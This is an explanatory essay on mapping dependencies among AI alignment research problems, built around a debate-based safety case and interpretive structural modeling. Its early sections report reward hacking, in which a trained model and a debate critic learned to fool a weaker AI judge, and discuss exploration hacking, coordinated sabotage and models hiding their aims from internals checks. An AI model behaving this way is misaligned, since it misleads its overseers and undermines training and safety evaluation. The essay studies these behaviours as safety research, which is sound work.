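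UK AISI wants a protocol that assumes people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, checks whether those errors could reverse the answer, and reports uncertainty if they could. A commenter under the agenda doubted that systematic error was a well-defined category, asking what error isn't systematic if one models people in enough detail. The team acknowledged in a reply that its approach would still rest on a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

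Experiments have made more progress than theory here, although with AI judges instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics while a weaker model judged its answers. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a second debater criticized each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed much closer to its peak. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

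But the critic learned to fool the judge too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the same experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes critiques full of bold type and capital letters that insisted there was a catastrophic flaw. In early runs accuracy collapsed, and the team had to limit the length of the critiques. Limits of up to 150 words worked, though they may also stop a critic from explaining a real but subtle mistake. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar study by Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

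These results support the claim that debate can reward correct answers, but only for short exchanges about problems with checkable solutions. Research questions are often much less clear-cut. Buhl and colleagues chose AI research partly because they expected less human bias there than in other domains. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues, however, that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

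### Distribution shift and tolerable errors

A model that behaves well in training may behave differently in deployment because it meets different situations (distribution shift). It might also have behaved well only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing debate training throughout deployment, so that the model always faces the same incentives. They aim to keep its error rate below some limit *ε*.

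This helps only if a few errors can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues make the cautious assumption that each error is as harmful as possible and part of a coordinated plan. The developers then have to show that sabotage needs more bad actions than the agent can take before the reset. In a made-up example, an agent that takes 2,000 actions at an error rate of 0.1% makes two errors on average. The developers would have a wide margin if sabotage took 20 bad actions, but their argument would fail if it took only one.

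Both claims were still open in late 2026. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of its list of research problems, asks how to maintain the error rate in deployment and how to limit what a system can do when it errs. It notes that continued training limits only the average number of mistakes, so a single serious one could still happen. For high-stakes uses, it suggests applying similar training to actions the model is considering, before the model takes any of them.

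The tree doesn't show some links between these claims and the others. Continued training uses the same debate rewards as the original training, so it can't keep the model honest unless the game rewards correct answers. The claims about deployment and tolerable errors also depend on each other. Developers can rely on continued training only if occasional errors are tolerable, and part of the argument that they are tolerable is that continued training limits what the agent can get away with. Someone would have to start with an assumed error rate and correct it later, a method engineers call tearing.

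### A priority that changed

In a reply under the agenda, a member of the team wrote that the exercise had suggested exploration hacking "might be a larger fraction of the problem than I had thought". The writer was very probably Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist and a co-author of the sketch, since the reply links to his own post on X. The writer found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable. The reply is a rare record of mapping a set of problems changing someone's view of which one matters most.

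The comment concerned inner alignment, and the sketch suggests how the change might have come about. It didn't come from counting links. Buhl and colleagues needed to explain how training could produce something other than good play. They considered that a model might manipulate its own training, which they thought unlikely at the level of ability they assumed. They also considered that training might get stuck by accident, and they had no good evidence against this. They treated exploration hacking as the main remaining danger.

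But they describe this judgment as "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box empty. If accidental failures are more common, exploration hacking will be a smaller share of the problem than the exercise suggested. Guan and Hou's results make this worth checking. The map at least records the guess where other researchers can find and test it.

### What is left to analyze if most problems are independent

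If most of the open questions are independent of one another, as UK AISI believes, a dependency map seems to have little to show.

A safety argument can require solutions to several problems even if researchers can work on each one independently. Suppose exploration hacking takes six years to solve, systematic human error four, stability three and distribution shift two, with no links between them, and the other parts of the argument are ready sooner. Separate teams can start on all four problems today, but nobody can complete the safety case for six years. Exploration hacking is the bottleneck as long as extra work could speed it up. If UK AISI is right, people trying to find bottlenecks should spend less effort looking for links between problems and more on judging how long each problem will take and how much extra researchers would help.

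The minority outside this "majority" might also matter a great deal. One candidate is finding situations where a model would behave badly, which UK AISI calls eliciting bad contexts. A solution could help detect exploration hacking. It might also produce training data that resembles deployment, which would reduce distribution shift, and Buhl and colleagues hope it could extend the argument to high-stakes uses. Progress on it could therefore help with three of the six open problems in the tree, though it isn't strictly necessary for any of them because other methods might work.

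The experiment has a less obvious link to the proof. A team could run it without waiting for the proof, but its usefulness depends on the proof being right. The earlier preprint defined stability using the chance that one subclaim is true given the others (a conditional probability), while the corrected theorem uses the chance that each is true on its own. Anyone who had tested arguments against the old definition would have measured the wrong property.

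Some of the same people now put much more weight on connections between research areas. In 2026, Irving, Pfau and other members of the UK AISI team founded Resolution, a nonprofit research organization, with researchers from Timaeus, a learning theory group. They expect different areas of research to fill gaps in one another. For example, learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behavior to aim for, which scalable oversight could supply. They also call debate "useless" if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria. They argue that if separate organizations exchange ideas only every six months, there may be very few exchanges before superintelligence arrives.

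The two positions are partly compatible. Many of the interactions that Resolution describes make a result easier to get or more valuable but are not dependencies. The need for reachable equilibria is a dependency, however, and it is central to the debate method. Each position also suited its purpose. The 2025 agenda was meant to attract outside specialists, who need problems they can work on alone, while Resolution wants to raise $100–150 million to put many lines of research in one organization. Neither includes data on how often a lack of progress on one problem has held up work on another. Researchers could collect some by recording each time they had to wait for someone else's result, or redo work because that result changed.

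### Whether one sketch can map the field

A sketch based on debate yields the problems that stand in the way of debate. If debate fails for some unrelated reason, a funder who followed the map may have paid for solutions that nobody needs. The commenter who questioned systematic human error expected that debate wouldn't work, but was still glad that the exercise had led to subproblems "that would be broadly useful". They mentioned that one could also start by asking what would make learning from human feedback work, or model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans with a learned model of its surroundings. UK AISI's team agreed in reply that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. Pfau had expressed the same hope a month earlier, suggesting that the same subproblems might still matter if one put a different oversight method into the argument.

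This is plausible for some of the problems in the tree. Any method that trains a model with rewards can fail if the model avoids certain behavior, and any method that relies on human judgment is subject to systematic human error. Distribution shift affects every trained model. Obfuscated arguments and stability are more specific to methods that break a question into parts. A funder who doubted debate could therefore still support work on the first three problems with some confidence.

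But the commenter and Pfau were both predicting what other sketches would contain. Separate teams could test these predictions by writing sketches for several other proposals, preferably without seeing the debate sketch first, and comparing the gaps. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the proposals differed a lot, since two oversight methods might have the same problems only because their designs are similar.

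Even several sketches could miss the same kind of problem. The commenter pointed out that UK AISI's list includes attempts to formalize vague ideas but not ways to develop them indirectly, such as by getting them from other learned processes. Some ideas may be too large to define before applying them. A method that turns gaps into well-defined problems will tend to leave out problems involving such ideas, which researchers may already have been neglecting.

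## Defining a dependency and collecting judgments

Once researchers have listed the subproblems, they have to decide which depend on which. Two people who know the field equally well can fill in the matrix differently, because "depends on" has several ordinary meanings.

### Five meanings of "depends on"

Whether scalable oversight (O) depends on verifying internals (V), or V on O, varies with the meaning of "depends." The table gives a reasonable answer in each direction under five meanings.

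| Meaning of "A depends on B" | Does O depend on V? | Does V depend on O? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can start A without B | No. Teams already train models through debate without reading their internals. | No. Researchers already study internals without it. |
| Nobody can finish A without B | Probably, at least for debate, because ruling out exploration hacking is likely to take some knowledge of internals. | Only if the tools produce more findings than people can check. |
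| Progress on B makes A easier | Yes. Judges could use signs that a debater is defending a claim it represents as false. | Yes. Trustworthy AI assistants could help check explanations of a model. |
| Problem B makes problem A worse | Yes. While nobody can read a model's aims, judges have only its outputs to go on. | Yes. While people can't check AI work, they can't safely leave the reading of internals to AI. |
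| Nobody can verify A without B | Probably. Outputs alone may not show whether a debater is holding back. | Not for test models with planted aims, because their makers know the right answers. |

Two people could agree on every fact about the research and still draw different maps. Someone thinking about when work can start would leave both cells of the matrix blank, while someone thinking about what helps would mark both, making O and V look coupled.

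A single phrase can also be ambiguous. Warfield and Cárdenas use "aggravates" as the relation in some of their maps, and a group could take "verifying internals aggravates oversight" to mean that the unsolved problem of reading internals makes oversight harder, as in the table. The group could also take it to mean that progress on reading internals harms oversight, for instance because developers train a model until its internals look harmless and the model learns to hide its aims.

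The earlier definition of *needs* is closest to "nobody can finish A without B". It also covers results that people need for verification, because it refers to a usable solution, and an oversight method isn't usable if nobody can tell whether it works.

A matrix should hold only one kind of relation, because people and software follow chains of links through it. Suppose progress on O would make V easier, and nobody can finish O without specifying goals. If the matrix uses the same mark for both links, it seems to show that nobody can finish V without specifying goals. But researchers might finish V without O, only more slowly.

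Some relations also weaken along a chain. If A makes B slightly easier and B makes C slightly easier, the effect of A on C may be negligible. Warfield and Cárdenas note that their maps show which problems aggravate which others, but not how strongly. Requirements are less prone to this weakening, because if nobody can finish A without B, and nobody can finish B without C, then nobody can finish A without C. A team that also wants to record what would help but isn't required can use a second matrix.

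The choice of relation also changes what a loop means. If teams had to finish O before starting V, and finish V before starting O, they could never start either. If each problem depends on the other only for its completion, two teams can start with rough versions and improve them together.

### Putting the questions to a group

Warfield and Cárdenas describe a procedure for collecting items and links from 6 to 12 people who know the subject. It begins with a question to the whole group, which for alignment might be "What stands in the way of a safety case for advanced AI?" People write their answers in silence for 20 to 30 minutes, so that dominant members can't set the direction. A facilitator then takes one idea at a time from each person and writes it where everyone can see it. The group clarifies the ideas without criticizing them, merges duplicates, and splits any statement that contains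 more than one idea. Finally, each person votes for the five ideas they consider most important.

In 43 of these sessions, groups produced 64 ideas on average. That is too many to compare in pairs, so the group usually shortens the list before the next stage.

A computer then shows the group one question at a time, each about one pair of items, such as "Does a usable solution to scalable oversight require a result from verifying internals?" People discuss the question and explain their reasons, then decide by majority vote. Warfield and Cárdenas think most of the learning happens while people exchange reasons. The facilitator should know how to run the process but stay out of the argument.

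A 6–5 vote and an 11–0 vote produce the same mark in the matrix, so it's worth also recording the count and the main reason. The group also needs a separate mark for "don't know", because otherwise a blank cell could mean either that the group saw no dependency or that nobody could answer.

Alignment researchers work in many organizations and may find it hard to meet for several hours. They could use the Delphi method instead, in which people answer separately and a neutral team passes their answers around. Warfield and Cárdenas seldom use it, because it is usually much slower and people benefit greatly from talking directly.

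### How software infers most of the answers

Warfield and Cárdenas also report on 31 linking sessions, in which groups used ISM to connect, on average, 22 items in 3.1 hours. Twenty-two items make 462 ordered pairs, but the software worked out many answers from ones the group had already given. They estimate that the average session would have taken 15.5 hours without this.

Their estimate assumes that the software infers 80% of the answers. They consider this typical, but they had no data on how many it inferred in these 31 sessions. If 80% is right, a group with 22 items answers about 92 questions and spends about two minutes on each.

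The software can use three rules:

- If A needs B and B needs C, then A needs C.
- If A needs B but doesn't need C, then B doesn't need C. Otherwise A would need C through B.
- If B needs C but A doesn't need C, then A doesn't need B, for the same reason.

These rules work only if "needs" includes indirect needs, which a group can easily forget. Suppose people agree that O needs a solution to exploration hacking (X). The next question is whether O needs V. They answer no, because they think V matters only for dealing with exploration hacking. By the second rule, the software infers that X doesn't need V. This rules out the link they had in mind, and they will never get a question about it. The question should therefore include the words "directly or through other problems".

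A mistaken yes can do even more damage. Suppose four problems need A, and B needs three others. If the group wrongly answers that A needs B, the software records that A and the four problems that need it all need B and the three problems B needs. That makes 5 × 4 = 20 entries, only one of which the group discussed. If *p* problems need A and B needs *q* problems, one wrong yes can create as many as (*p* + 1)(*q* + 1) false entries, or fewer if some of the entries are true for other reasons.

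The finished matrix doesn't reveal the mistake, because the software has made every inferred answer consistent with it. The order of the questions also matters, because a question that might have revealed the conflict is never asked if the software has already inferred its answer. Groups can reduce this risk by starting with the pairs they feel surest about and discussing a sample of the inferred links at the end. Warfield and Cárdenas have the group examine and amend the finished map, which gives people a chance to catch such errors, though they will probably notice a strange link more easily than a missing one.

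If the list is short, a group can judge every pair directly, without inference. Eight problems form 56 ordered pairs, which would take a little under two hours at two minutes each.

### Disagreement within groups

People begin these sessions with very different views. In the 43 idea sessions, an average of 33 of the 64 ideas were in at least one person's top five. If everyone had agreed, the number would have been five. Nine people who each picked five ideas at random would also have chosen about 33 different ideas, so the votes in a typical group may have been barely more concentrated than chance. Warfield and Cárdenas use an index of disagreement that is zero when everyone agrees. The average was 5.6, and a value above five usually means that a group is closer to complete disagreement than to consensus.

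Warfield (1995) named this pattern in *Spreadthink*. He argued that it makes groups around the world ineffective on complex issues when they don't recognize or compensate for it. In his view, it appears in every group and with every problem, and people have to learn more about the issue and each other's views before they can decide well together.

The voting figures may exaggerate the disagreement. Some of the 64 ideas probably overlapped, so two people could choose different statements but have much the same concern. Participants were also voting on importance, and they might agree more about whether one problem depends on another. The linking sessions were meant as the remedy, but averages of items and hours can't show whether they brought anyone's views closer together.

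A map drawn by one expert could mostly reflect that expert's opinions. A group can find out how much its members disagree by having them answer each question privately, then again after discussing it, and keeping both sets of answers.

### Recording the reason for each link

Ordinary ISM records only a yes or no for each possible link. Jena, Sidharth and colleagues (2017), in *Total Interpretive Structural Modeling (TISM)*, use an extended version that also records an interpretation of each direct link and of the more significant indirect ones. They apply it to the obstacles to developing a smartphone manufacturing industry, which they arrange in five levels.

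A map of alignment research would benefit from recording the reason for each link, because those reasons may stop being true. Suppose a group records that X needs V "because only knowledge of internals can show that a model is holding back". If learning theorists later find another way to show it, readers can see that the link no longer holds. If the cell contained only a mark, they would have to reconstruct the original discussion.

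Written reasons also show when people mean different things by "needs". Two people may both vote that O needs V, one because they think oversight is impossible without V and the other because they think V would be useful. Only the first reason supports a link. If a written reason is wrong, other researchers can argue with it.

### Drafting a matrix with a language model

Filling in a large matrix by hand takes a lot of work. Bank and Herber (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented (Knowledge Graph), and Large Language Model-Driven Design Structure Matrix (DSM)*, cite a matrix of 84 Xerox printer parts that took 140 person-hours. Another, for a Pratt & Whitney jet engine, took a doctoral student four months. So several engineers have tried using language models to write a first draft.

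Koh (2023), in *Using a Large Language Model to generate a Design Structure Matrix*, had GPT-3.5 fill in a matrix for a diesel engine using passages retrieved from various texts. The best run, which used YouTube comments, matched an expert matrix on 357 of 462 entries, or 77.3%. A blank matrix would have scored higher, matching 398 entries, or 86%, because only 64 of the 462 entries were links.

The F1 score is a better measure for a matrix that is mostly blank. It combines the share of proposed links that are real with the share of real links that the model finds. The score ranges from 0 for a blank matrix to 1 for a perfect one.

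Bank and Herber tested five models on two small systems. The best F1 score was 0.85 for judging which parts of a power screwdriver are close together, and 0.91 for judging which parts of a small satellite belong to which others. These scores exclude pairs for which a model answered "unsure". Giving the models reference documents didn't reliably help, and the best accuracy was lower when the models had to name the parts as well as link them.

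The results also got much worse when the prompt left out details such as the type of relation. Potters and Hofman (2026) found something similar in *Auto-DSM Under the Lens* with a refrigerator and an invented system. Models gave highly reproducible answers when the input was well structured, but they were sensitive to ambiguity, inconsistent definitions of dependency, and the wording of the prompt. They also sometimes answered when they should have abstained.

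Judging whether one research problem needs another is much harder than judging whether two parts of a screwdriver are close together. *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models* (2026) is a closer comparison, because it tested models on finding dependencies between written requirements for a system. Without task-specific guidance, the models' F1 scores for particular types of dependency averaged only 0.29. They did best at recognizing pairs with no dependency. Direction matters too, since O can need X without X needing O. Koh (2025) has since studied asymmetrical links like this in *Retrieving Asymmetrical Indirect Links Through Large Language Models*.

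Many of the tested models are far weaker than those available in late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. But even for a very capable model, the prompt has to specify which meaning of "depends on" to use. A model's draft based on published papers may also repeat links researchers have already noticed, while the ones they have missed are more valuable. One sensible approach is for people to answer first and then look at the model's answers and reasons, paying most attention to links nobody in the group had proposed. If they saw the draft first, they might simply accept it.

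### An invented map of eight problems

The methods in later sections all use the invented example below. Its problems are real, and most of its links follow the debate-based safety argument described earlier, but the example simplifies them a good deal. Goal specification, labeled G in the earlier tables, is now S, and G now stands for stable behavior in deployment, which researchers often call generalization.

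| | Problem | What would count as a usable result |
|---|---|---|
| **S** | Goal specification | A standard that tells judges which answers to reward |
| **H** | Human error in judging | A way to keep judges' systematic mistakes from changing the verdict |
| **T** | Test models with known misalignment | A varied set of models with hidden aims that their makers planted on purpose |
| **V** | Verifying internals | Tools that find those aims in nine out of ten test models, with findings that people can rely on |
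| **X** | Exploration hacking | Good evidence that a model isn't avoiding behavior that training would reward |
| **O** | Scalable oversight | A training method that rewards correct answers to questions people can't check unaided |
| **G** | Stable behavior in deployment | A low limit on how often the model misbehaves once people are using it |
| **C** | Deployment safety case | A complete argument that the system is safe for a stated use |

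The map has ten links, each with its reason, as in total ISM:

| Link | Reason |
|---|---|
| O needs S | Judges need a standard for deciding which answers to reward. |
| O needs H | If judges are reliably wrong about something, training will reward the model for exploiting their mistake. |
| O needs X | Training can't reinforce good answers that the model never gives. |
| X needs V | From the outside, a model that holds back can look like one that has nothing better to offer. |
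| V needs T | To show that a tool finds hidden aims, researchers have to try it on models whose hidden aims they know. |
| V needs O | The tools produce more findings than people can check unaided. |
| G needs O | Developers keep behavior stable by continuing the same oversight training during deployment. |
| C needs O | The safety case relies on the claim that training rewarded correct answers. |
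| C needs X | The safety case has to include evidence that the model didn't hold back in training. |
| C needs G | Good behavior in training says little about safety if it doesn't continue in deployment. |

The matrix is read the same way as the earlier ones, except that a 1 marks each link, because X is now the label of a problem.

| | S | H | T | V | X | O | G | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
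| **S** | · | | | | | | | |
| **H** | | · | | | | | | |
| **T** | | | · | | | | | |
| **V** | | | 1 | · | | 1 | | |
| **X** | | | | 1 | · | | | |
| **O** | 1 | 1 | | | 1 | · | | |
| **G** | | | | | | 1 | · | |
| **C** | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | · |

The matrix shows only direct needs. C needs X and X needs V, so C needs V indirectly, and the cell in row C under V is blank. C also needs X indirectly, through O, but the cell under X is marked because the safety case itself must present the evidence about exploration hacking.

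Of the ten links, "V needs O" is perhaps the weakest, since researchers might find a way to reduce the tools' findings to a few that people can check by hand. "O needs S" is stronger for questions about values than for questions of fact, where the standard may simply be whether the answer is true.

The 46 blank cells are judgments too. The cell in row T under V is blank because the example assumes that makers of test models can confirm from behavior alone that they have planted a hidden aim. If they had to read the model's internals to be sure, T would need V. G doesn't directly need V here because continued training is supposed to keep the model's behavior stable. Someone who worried that a model might misbehave once, at a moment that mattered, could reasonably want to check its internals as well and mark the cell in row G under V.

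## Sorting problems into levels with interpretive structural modeling

Interpretive structural modeling (ISM) turns a matrix of direct needs into a graph with levels, in which each problem sits above the problems it needs. The method only works out what follows from links people have already agreed on. The eight-problem map has ten such links. *SmartISM* (Ahmad, 2021) reports 46 publications on the method from 2007 and 1,200 from 2020, most commonly in business and engineering.

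### Finding the indirect needs

For convenience, the calculation starts with a 1 in every diagonal cell, as if each problem depended on itself. These entries preserve short chains of links when the next step adds longer chains. The matrix now holds 18 ones, ten for the links and eight on the diagonal.

The next step multiplies the matrix *M* by itself using Boolean arithmetic, in which 1 + 1 = 1. The product has a 1 in row *i* and column *j* whenever problem *i* needs some problem *k* that needs *j*. For example, X needs V and V needs O, so row X gains a 1 under O. This finds every chain of two links and raises the number of ones to 30. Multiplying by *M* again finds the chains of three links and gives 35 ones, and a third multiplication gives 36. A fourth changes nothing, so the calculation stops. The last entry to appear is G's need for T, because that chain has four links: G needs O, O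 needs X, X needs V, and V needs T.

Warshall's algorithm gets the same answer in a single pass. It takes the problems one at a time, finds every row with a mark in that problem's column, and copies the problem's own marks into those rows. At V, it copies V's marks into row X, because X needs V, and this adds T and O to that row. At X, it adds T and V to rows O and C. By the time it reaches O, rows V, X, G and C all have a mark in column O, so copying O's marks into them fills the remaining gaps.

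The result is called the reachability matrix. An asterisk marks each indirect need.

| | S | H | T | V | X | O | G | C | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S** Goal specification | 1 | | | | | | | | 1 |
| **H** Human error | | 1 | | | | | | | 1 |
| **T** Test models | | | 1 | | | | | | 1 |
| **V** Verifying internals | 1* | 1* | 1 | 1 | 1* | 1 | | | 6 |
| **X** Exploration hacking | 1* | 1* | 1* | 1 | 1 | 1* | | | 6 |
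| **O** Scalable oversight | 1 | 1 | 1* | 1* | 1 | 1 | | | 6 |
| **G** Stable behavior | 1* | 1* | 1* | 1* | 1* | 1 | 1 | | 7 |
| **C** Safety case | 1* | 1* | 1* | 1* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Driving power** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | |

A problem's driving power is the number of problems that need it, and its dependence is the number of problems it needs. Both counts include indirect needs and the problem itself. Most published ISM studies record "A influences B" rather than "A needs B", so they calculate driving power by adding up rows instead of columns.

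### From the matrix to levels

Two problems belong to the same coupled block if each needs the other, directly or indirectly. V, X and O form a block because their rows are identical and each row has marks in the other two problems' columns. X needs V directly, but V needs X only indirectly, because V needs O and O needs X.

To find the levels, the software lists everything each problem depends on and everything that depends on it. If every problem on the first list is also on the second, the problem being checked depends on nothing outside its own block. S, H and T each depend only on themselves, so they form level 1, and the software removes them from all the lists. V, X and O now depend only on one another, so they form level 2. Repeating the process puts G in level 3 and C in level 4.

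The last step is to draw the graph with as few arrows as possible. C needs the block, but it also needs G, and G needs the block, so the arrow from C to G is enough to show both. Five arrows remain:

```
Level 4                 C  Safety case
                              |
                              v
Level 3                 G  Stable behavior
                              |
                              v
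               +-----------------------------+
Level 2        |  O  Scalable oversight      |
               |  X  Exploration hacking     |
               |  V  Verifying internals     |
               +-----------------------------+
                  |           |           |
                  v           v           v
Level 1           S           H           T
```

The graph is much easier to read than the matrix, but it leaves out some of what the group decided. The arrow from C to G replaces the direct link from C to X. The graph also doesn't show that only V needs T directly, or that only O needs S and H. Anyone using the graph to plan work should keep the original ten links beside it.

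A problem's level can also depend on which end the software starts from. Suppose the safety case also needed a legal definition of the system's permitted use, which did not depend on any other problem. The procedure above would put the definition in level 1 with S, H and T. The version Ahmad describes starts with the items that influence no others, here only C, and would then put the definition beside G, just below C. Both graphs are correct, but the first shows how early people could finish the definition and the second shows how late they could leave it. A problem in the bottom level is therefore not necessarily urgent.

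### Driving power and the MICMAC chart

ISM studies usually go on to plot driving power against dependence, using a method called MICMAC. Its full French name means "cross-impact matrix multiplication applied to classification". J. C. Duperrin and Michel Godet developed it in the 1970s, around the same time as ISM. The chart splits each axis at the midpoint, which gives four groups. With eight problems the scores run from 1 to 8, so the split falls at 4.5:

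| | Dependence below 4.5 | Dependence above 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Driving power above 4.5** | Independent: S, H, T | Linkage: O, X, V |
| **Driving power below 4.5** | Autonomous: none | Dependent: G, C |

"Independent" problems affect many others and depend on few. "Linkage" problems affect many and depend on many, so a change in one spreads to others and may in turn affect the first. "Dependent" problems mostly result from others, and "autonomous" problems have little connection to the rest. Researchers commonly recommend working first on problems with high driving power, which in this example are S, H and T.

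We can reasonably call those three the foundations of this map, because none of them needs anything else on the list and nobody can finish any of the other five problems without all three. But we can learn little about each one from their shared score of 6. Only O needs S directly, and only V needs T directly. They score the same because O and V are in the same block, and any problem that feeds one member of a block gets credit for the whole block and everything above it. S's score of 6 depends entirely on O needing S for questions of fact, so if that link is doubtful, the score is too.

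The three problems are also foundations only within this particular list. For example, making realistic test models might require knowing how hidden aims arise in ordinary training, a problem the list doesn't include. Warfield and Cárdenas object to a similar habit among people who read ISM graphs, calling the problems at the starting end "root causes". They say that the label has no general validity, and that before using it people should look beyond the list for problems that make the supposed root causes worse, or add numbers to the links. Warfield had already discussed how people misuse and misread these graphs in *Problematiques* (1990).

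A problem's group also depends on the length of the list. If someone added two problems with no links, the scores could run from 1 to 10 and the split would move to 5.5. O, X and V, with a driving power of 5, would change from "linkage" to "dependent" even though their links had not changed. The scores are more informative than the group names.

Like any map that records only links, the levels and the chart can't show which problem is the bottleneck. If building a good set of test models took six months and solving exploration hacking took six years, T would still have the higher driving power.

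### The analytical powertrain workshop at Ford

The best-documented use of ISM on a long list of problems is probably a five-day workshop at Ford in April 1992. Participants met to define what the company meant by "analytical powertrain". The problems they listed concerned solid modeling, engineering databases and persuading Ford's powertrain offices to adopt new ways of working.

Participants named 127 technical and cultural problems they expected in developing and introducing the system. They used ISM software to sort these into 14 categories by asking whether pairs of problems had significant features in common. Each participant also voted for the five most important problems, giving five points to the first and one to the fifth. Thirty-five problems received at least one vote, but participants only had time to structure 26 of them, drawn from those with the highest scores.

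The group then considered, for each pair of problems, whether one aggravates the other. The facilitators told participants to assume that both problems were already troublesome, and compared aggravation to throwing gasoline on a fire. Warfield called a graph built this way a problematique. Each arrow runs from a problem to one that it aggravates, the reverse of the arrows in the eight-problem example. *Ford Motor Company Problematique* (Warfield, Staley and Broome, 1992) shows the 26 problems in eight stages from left to right.

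Warfield and Cárdenas score each problem in three ways:

- The position score is 8 for a problem in the leftmost stage, 7 in the next, and so on down to 1.
- The antecedent score is the number of problems that aggravate it, directly or indirectly.
- The succedent score is the number of problems that it aggravates, directly or indirectly.

The net score is the position score plus the succedent score minus the antecedent score. A high net score means that a problem makes many others worse and that few others make it worse. To score a category, Warfield and Cárdenas add up the scores of its problems:

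| Category (problems on the map) | Vote points | Vote rank | Position | Antecedent | Succedent | Net score | Net rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete scoping and planning (6) | 50 | 1 | 34 | 32 | 71 | 73 | 1 |
| Misperceptions about technology (3) | 9 | 4 | 11 | 17 | 46 | 40 | 2 |
| Lack of readiness for technology (4) | 22 | 2 | 21 | 27 | 39 | 33 | 3 |
| Lack of implementation tools standards (1) | 5 | 10 (tie) | 6 | 0 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
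| Cultural barriers (2) | 6 | 7 (tie) | 9 | 17 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Lack of skills and training (2) | 5 | 10 (tie) | 9 | 17 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Three categories with no problems on the map | 0 | lowest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 (tie) |
| Current operational constraints (1) | 7 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 | −1 | 10 |
| Ineffective management participation (2) | 19 | 3 | 7 | 27 | 11 | −9 | 11 |
| Development resources (1) | 6 | 7 (tie) | 2 | 21 | 3 | −16 | 12 (tie) |
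| User participation (1) | 6 | 7 (tie) | 2 | 21 | 3 | −16 | 12 (tie) |
| Software development (3) | 8 | 5 | 9 | 42 | 10 | −23 | 14 |

The handbook prints −11 for ineffective management participation, but the component scores add up to −9. The ranking is the same either way.

Incomplete scoping and planning came first in both rankings, but other problems moved a long way. Ineffective management participation fell from third to eleventh, and lack of implementation tools standards rose from a tie for tenth to fourth. Warfield and Cárdenas explain the fall by noting that managers can't participate effectively while the planning is incomplete, people misunderstand the technology, and the technology isn't ready. They give similar advice about software development, where they expect problems to return if a team attacks them directly but ignores the ones that aggravate them.

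This seems a useful way to think about the project, but the rankings deserve some caution. Management participation fell eight places partly because three categories with no problems on the map scored zero and so ranked above it. Among the eleven categories on the map, it fell from third to eighth.

The category also combines two different problems. One is resistance to change by users and management. *Problematique for Developing and Implementing Analytical Powertrain* (1999), a later printing of the graph, shows this problem in a cycle with limited financial resources and failure to get all the powertrain offices on board. Problems in a cycle all aggravate one another, so they should have the same scores, which makes resistance to change −16. That leaves a net score of +7 for the category's other problem, a lack of consensus among middle managers about who does what. The positive score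 means that this problem aggravates more problems than aggravate it. A manager who looked only at the category's rank might have postponed working on it.

Adding up scores also favors categories with more problems. "Incomplete scoping and planning" has six problems and averages about 12 points, while "misperceptions about technology" averages about 13. "Lack of implementation tools standards" has one problem, the lack of a shared dictionary for communicating precisely, which scores 19. Ranked by average score, that category would come first and scoping third.

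The dictionary problem's position score is also somewhat arbitrary. Nothing on the map aggravates it, so it could have gone in the leftmost stage and scored 8, but the graph has it in the third stage, where it scores 6. The legal definition example has the same ambiguity about levels.

### What the changed ranking is evidence of

The workshop group voted on which problems were most important and then, after discussing the links, produced a map that gave a different ranking. This does not show that the second ranking is better. The vote measured how important people thought each problem was, while the net score measures how near a problem is to the start of the chains, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Applying the Ford formula to the eight-problem map gives 9 each for S, H and T, 2 each for O, X and V, −3 for G and −6 for C. The safety case (C) scores lowest because it comes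 last, even though the rest of the work is meant to produce it.

The net score also counts nearly the same thing twice. A problem on the left tends to aggravate many others and be aggravated by few, and it also gets a higher position score for being on the left.

Testing whether the new ranking was better would require comparing projects that followed it with similar projects that followed the vote. The closest thing to a record of results comes from a later Ford project. *Enterprise Integration of Product Development Data* (Staley and Warfield, 2007) reports that a large team of Ford engineers and system developers used Warfield's wider program of methods in the mid-1990s to create C3P, a company-wide system for designing, engineering and manufacturing cars. It also reports that C3P's basic design was still useful in 2007 and had changed only through technology upgrades. Staley and Warfield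 had both worked on the 1992 map, so this is the practitioners' own account.

C3P spread after Ford started two vehicle programs with it in 1996. WardsAuto's *Ford's C3P Moves Ahead* (1999) reported that the project's director expected more than 40 programs in 1999 and more than 60 by 2000. An earlier WardsAuto report, *C3P new acronym signals big change at Ford*, gave a forecast of a 35% to 40% gain in engineering productivity. Even if Ford achieved that gain, it would have come from the software and the new ways of working as well as from any planning method, and nobody can separate their effects without a comparison.

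Ford kept using the method. George Mason University has photographs of further sessions at the company in 1993 and 1994, along with a 1998 plan for a $3.3 million dedicated workspace, which Ford never built. Repeated use suggests that some people at the company found the sessions worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that the rankings were right.

### Faulty matrices in published studies

Many published ISM models contain calculation mistakes. *SmartISM*, a longer paper accompanying Ahmad's software of the same name, recalculated 77 studies and found that only 29 had applied the method correctly, even ignoring whether they included the longer chains of links. Ahmad cites 18 studies with missing or wrong indirect links. Other studies put items in the wrong level, or added and removed arrows in the final drawing, changing which items were connected.

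A small programming mistake can cause this. Ahmad notes that Warshall's algorithm finds chains of any length only if it updates the matrix as it goes. If it always works from the original matrix, it finds no chains longer than two links. On the eight-problem map, that would miss six of the 36 entries. T's driving power would fall from 6 to 3, below V's at 4 and O's and X's at 5, so test models would look less important than each of the three problems that nobody can finish without them. The levels would still be correct, so the graph would not reveal the mistake.

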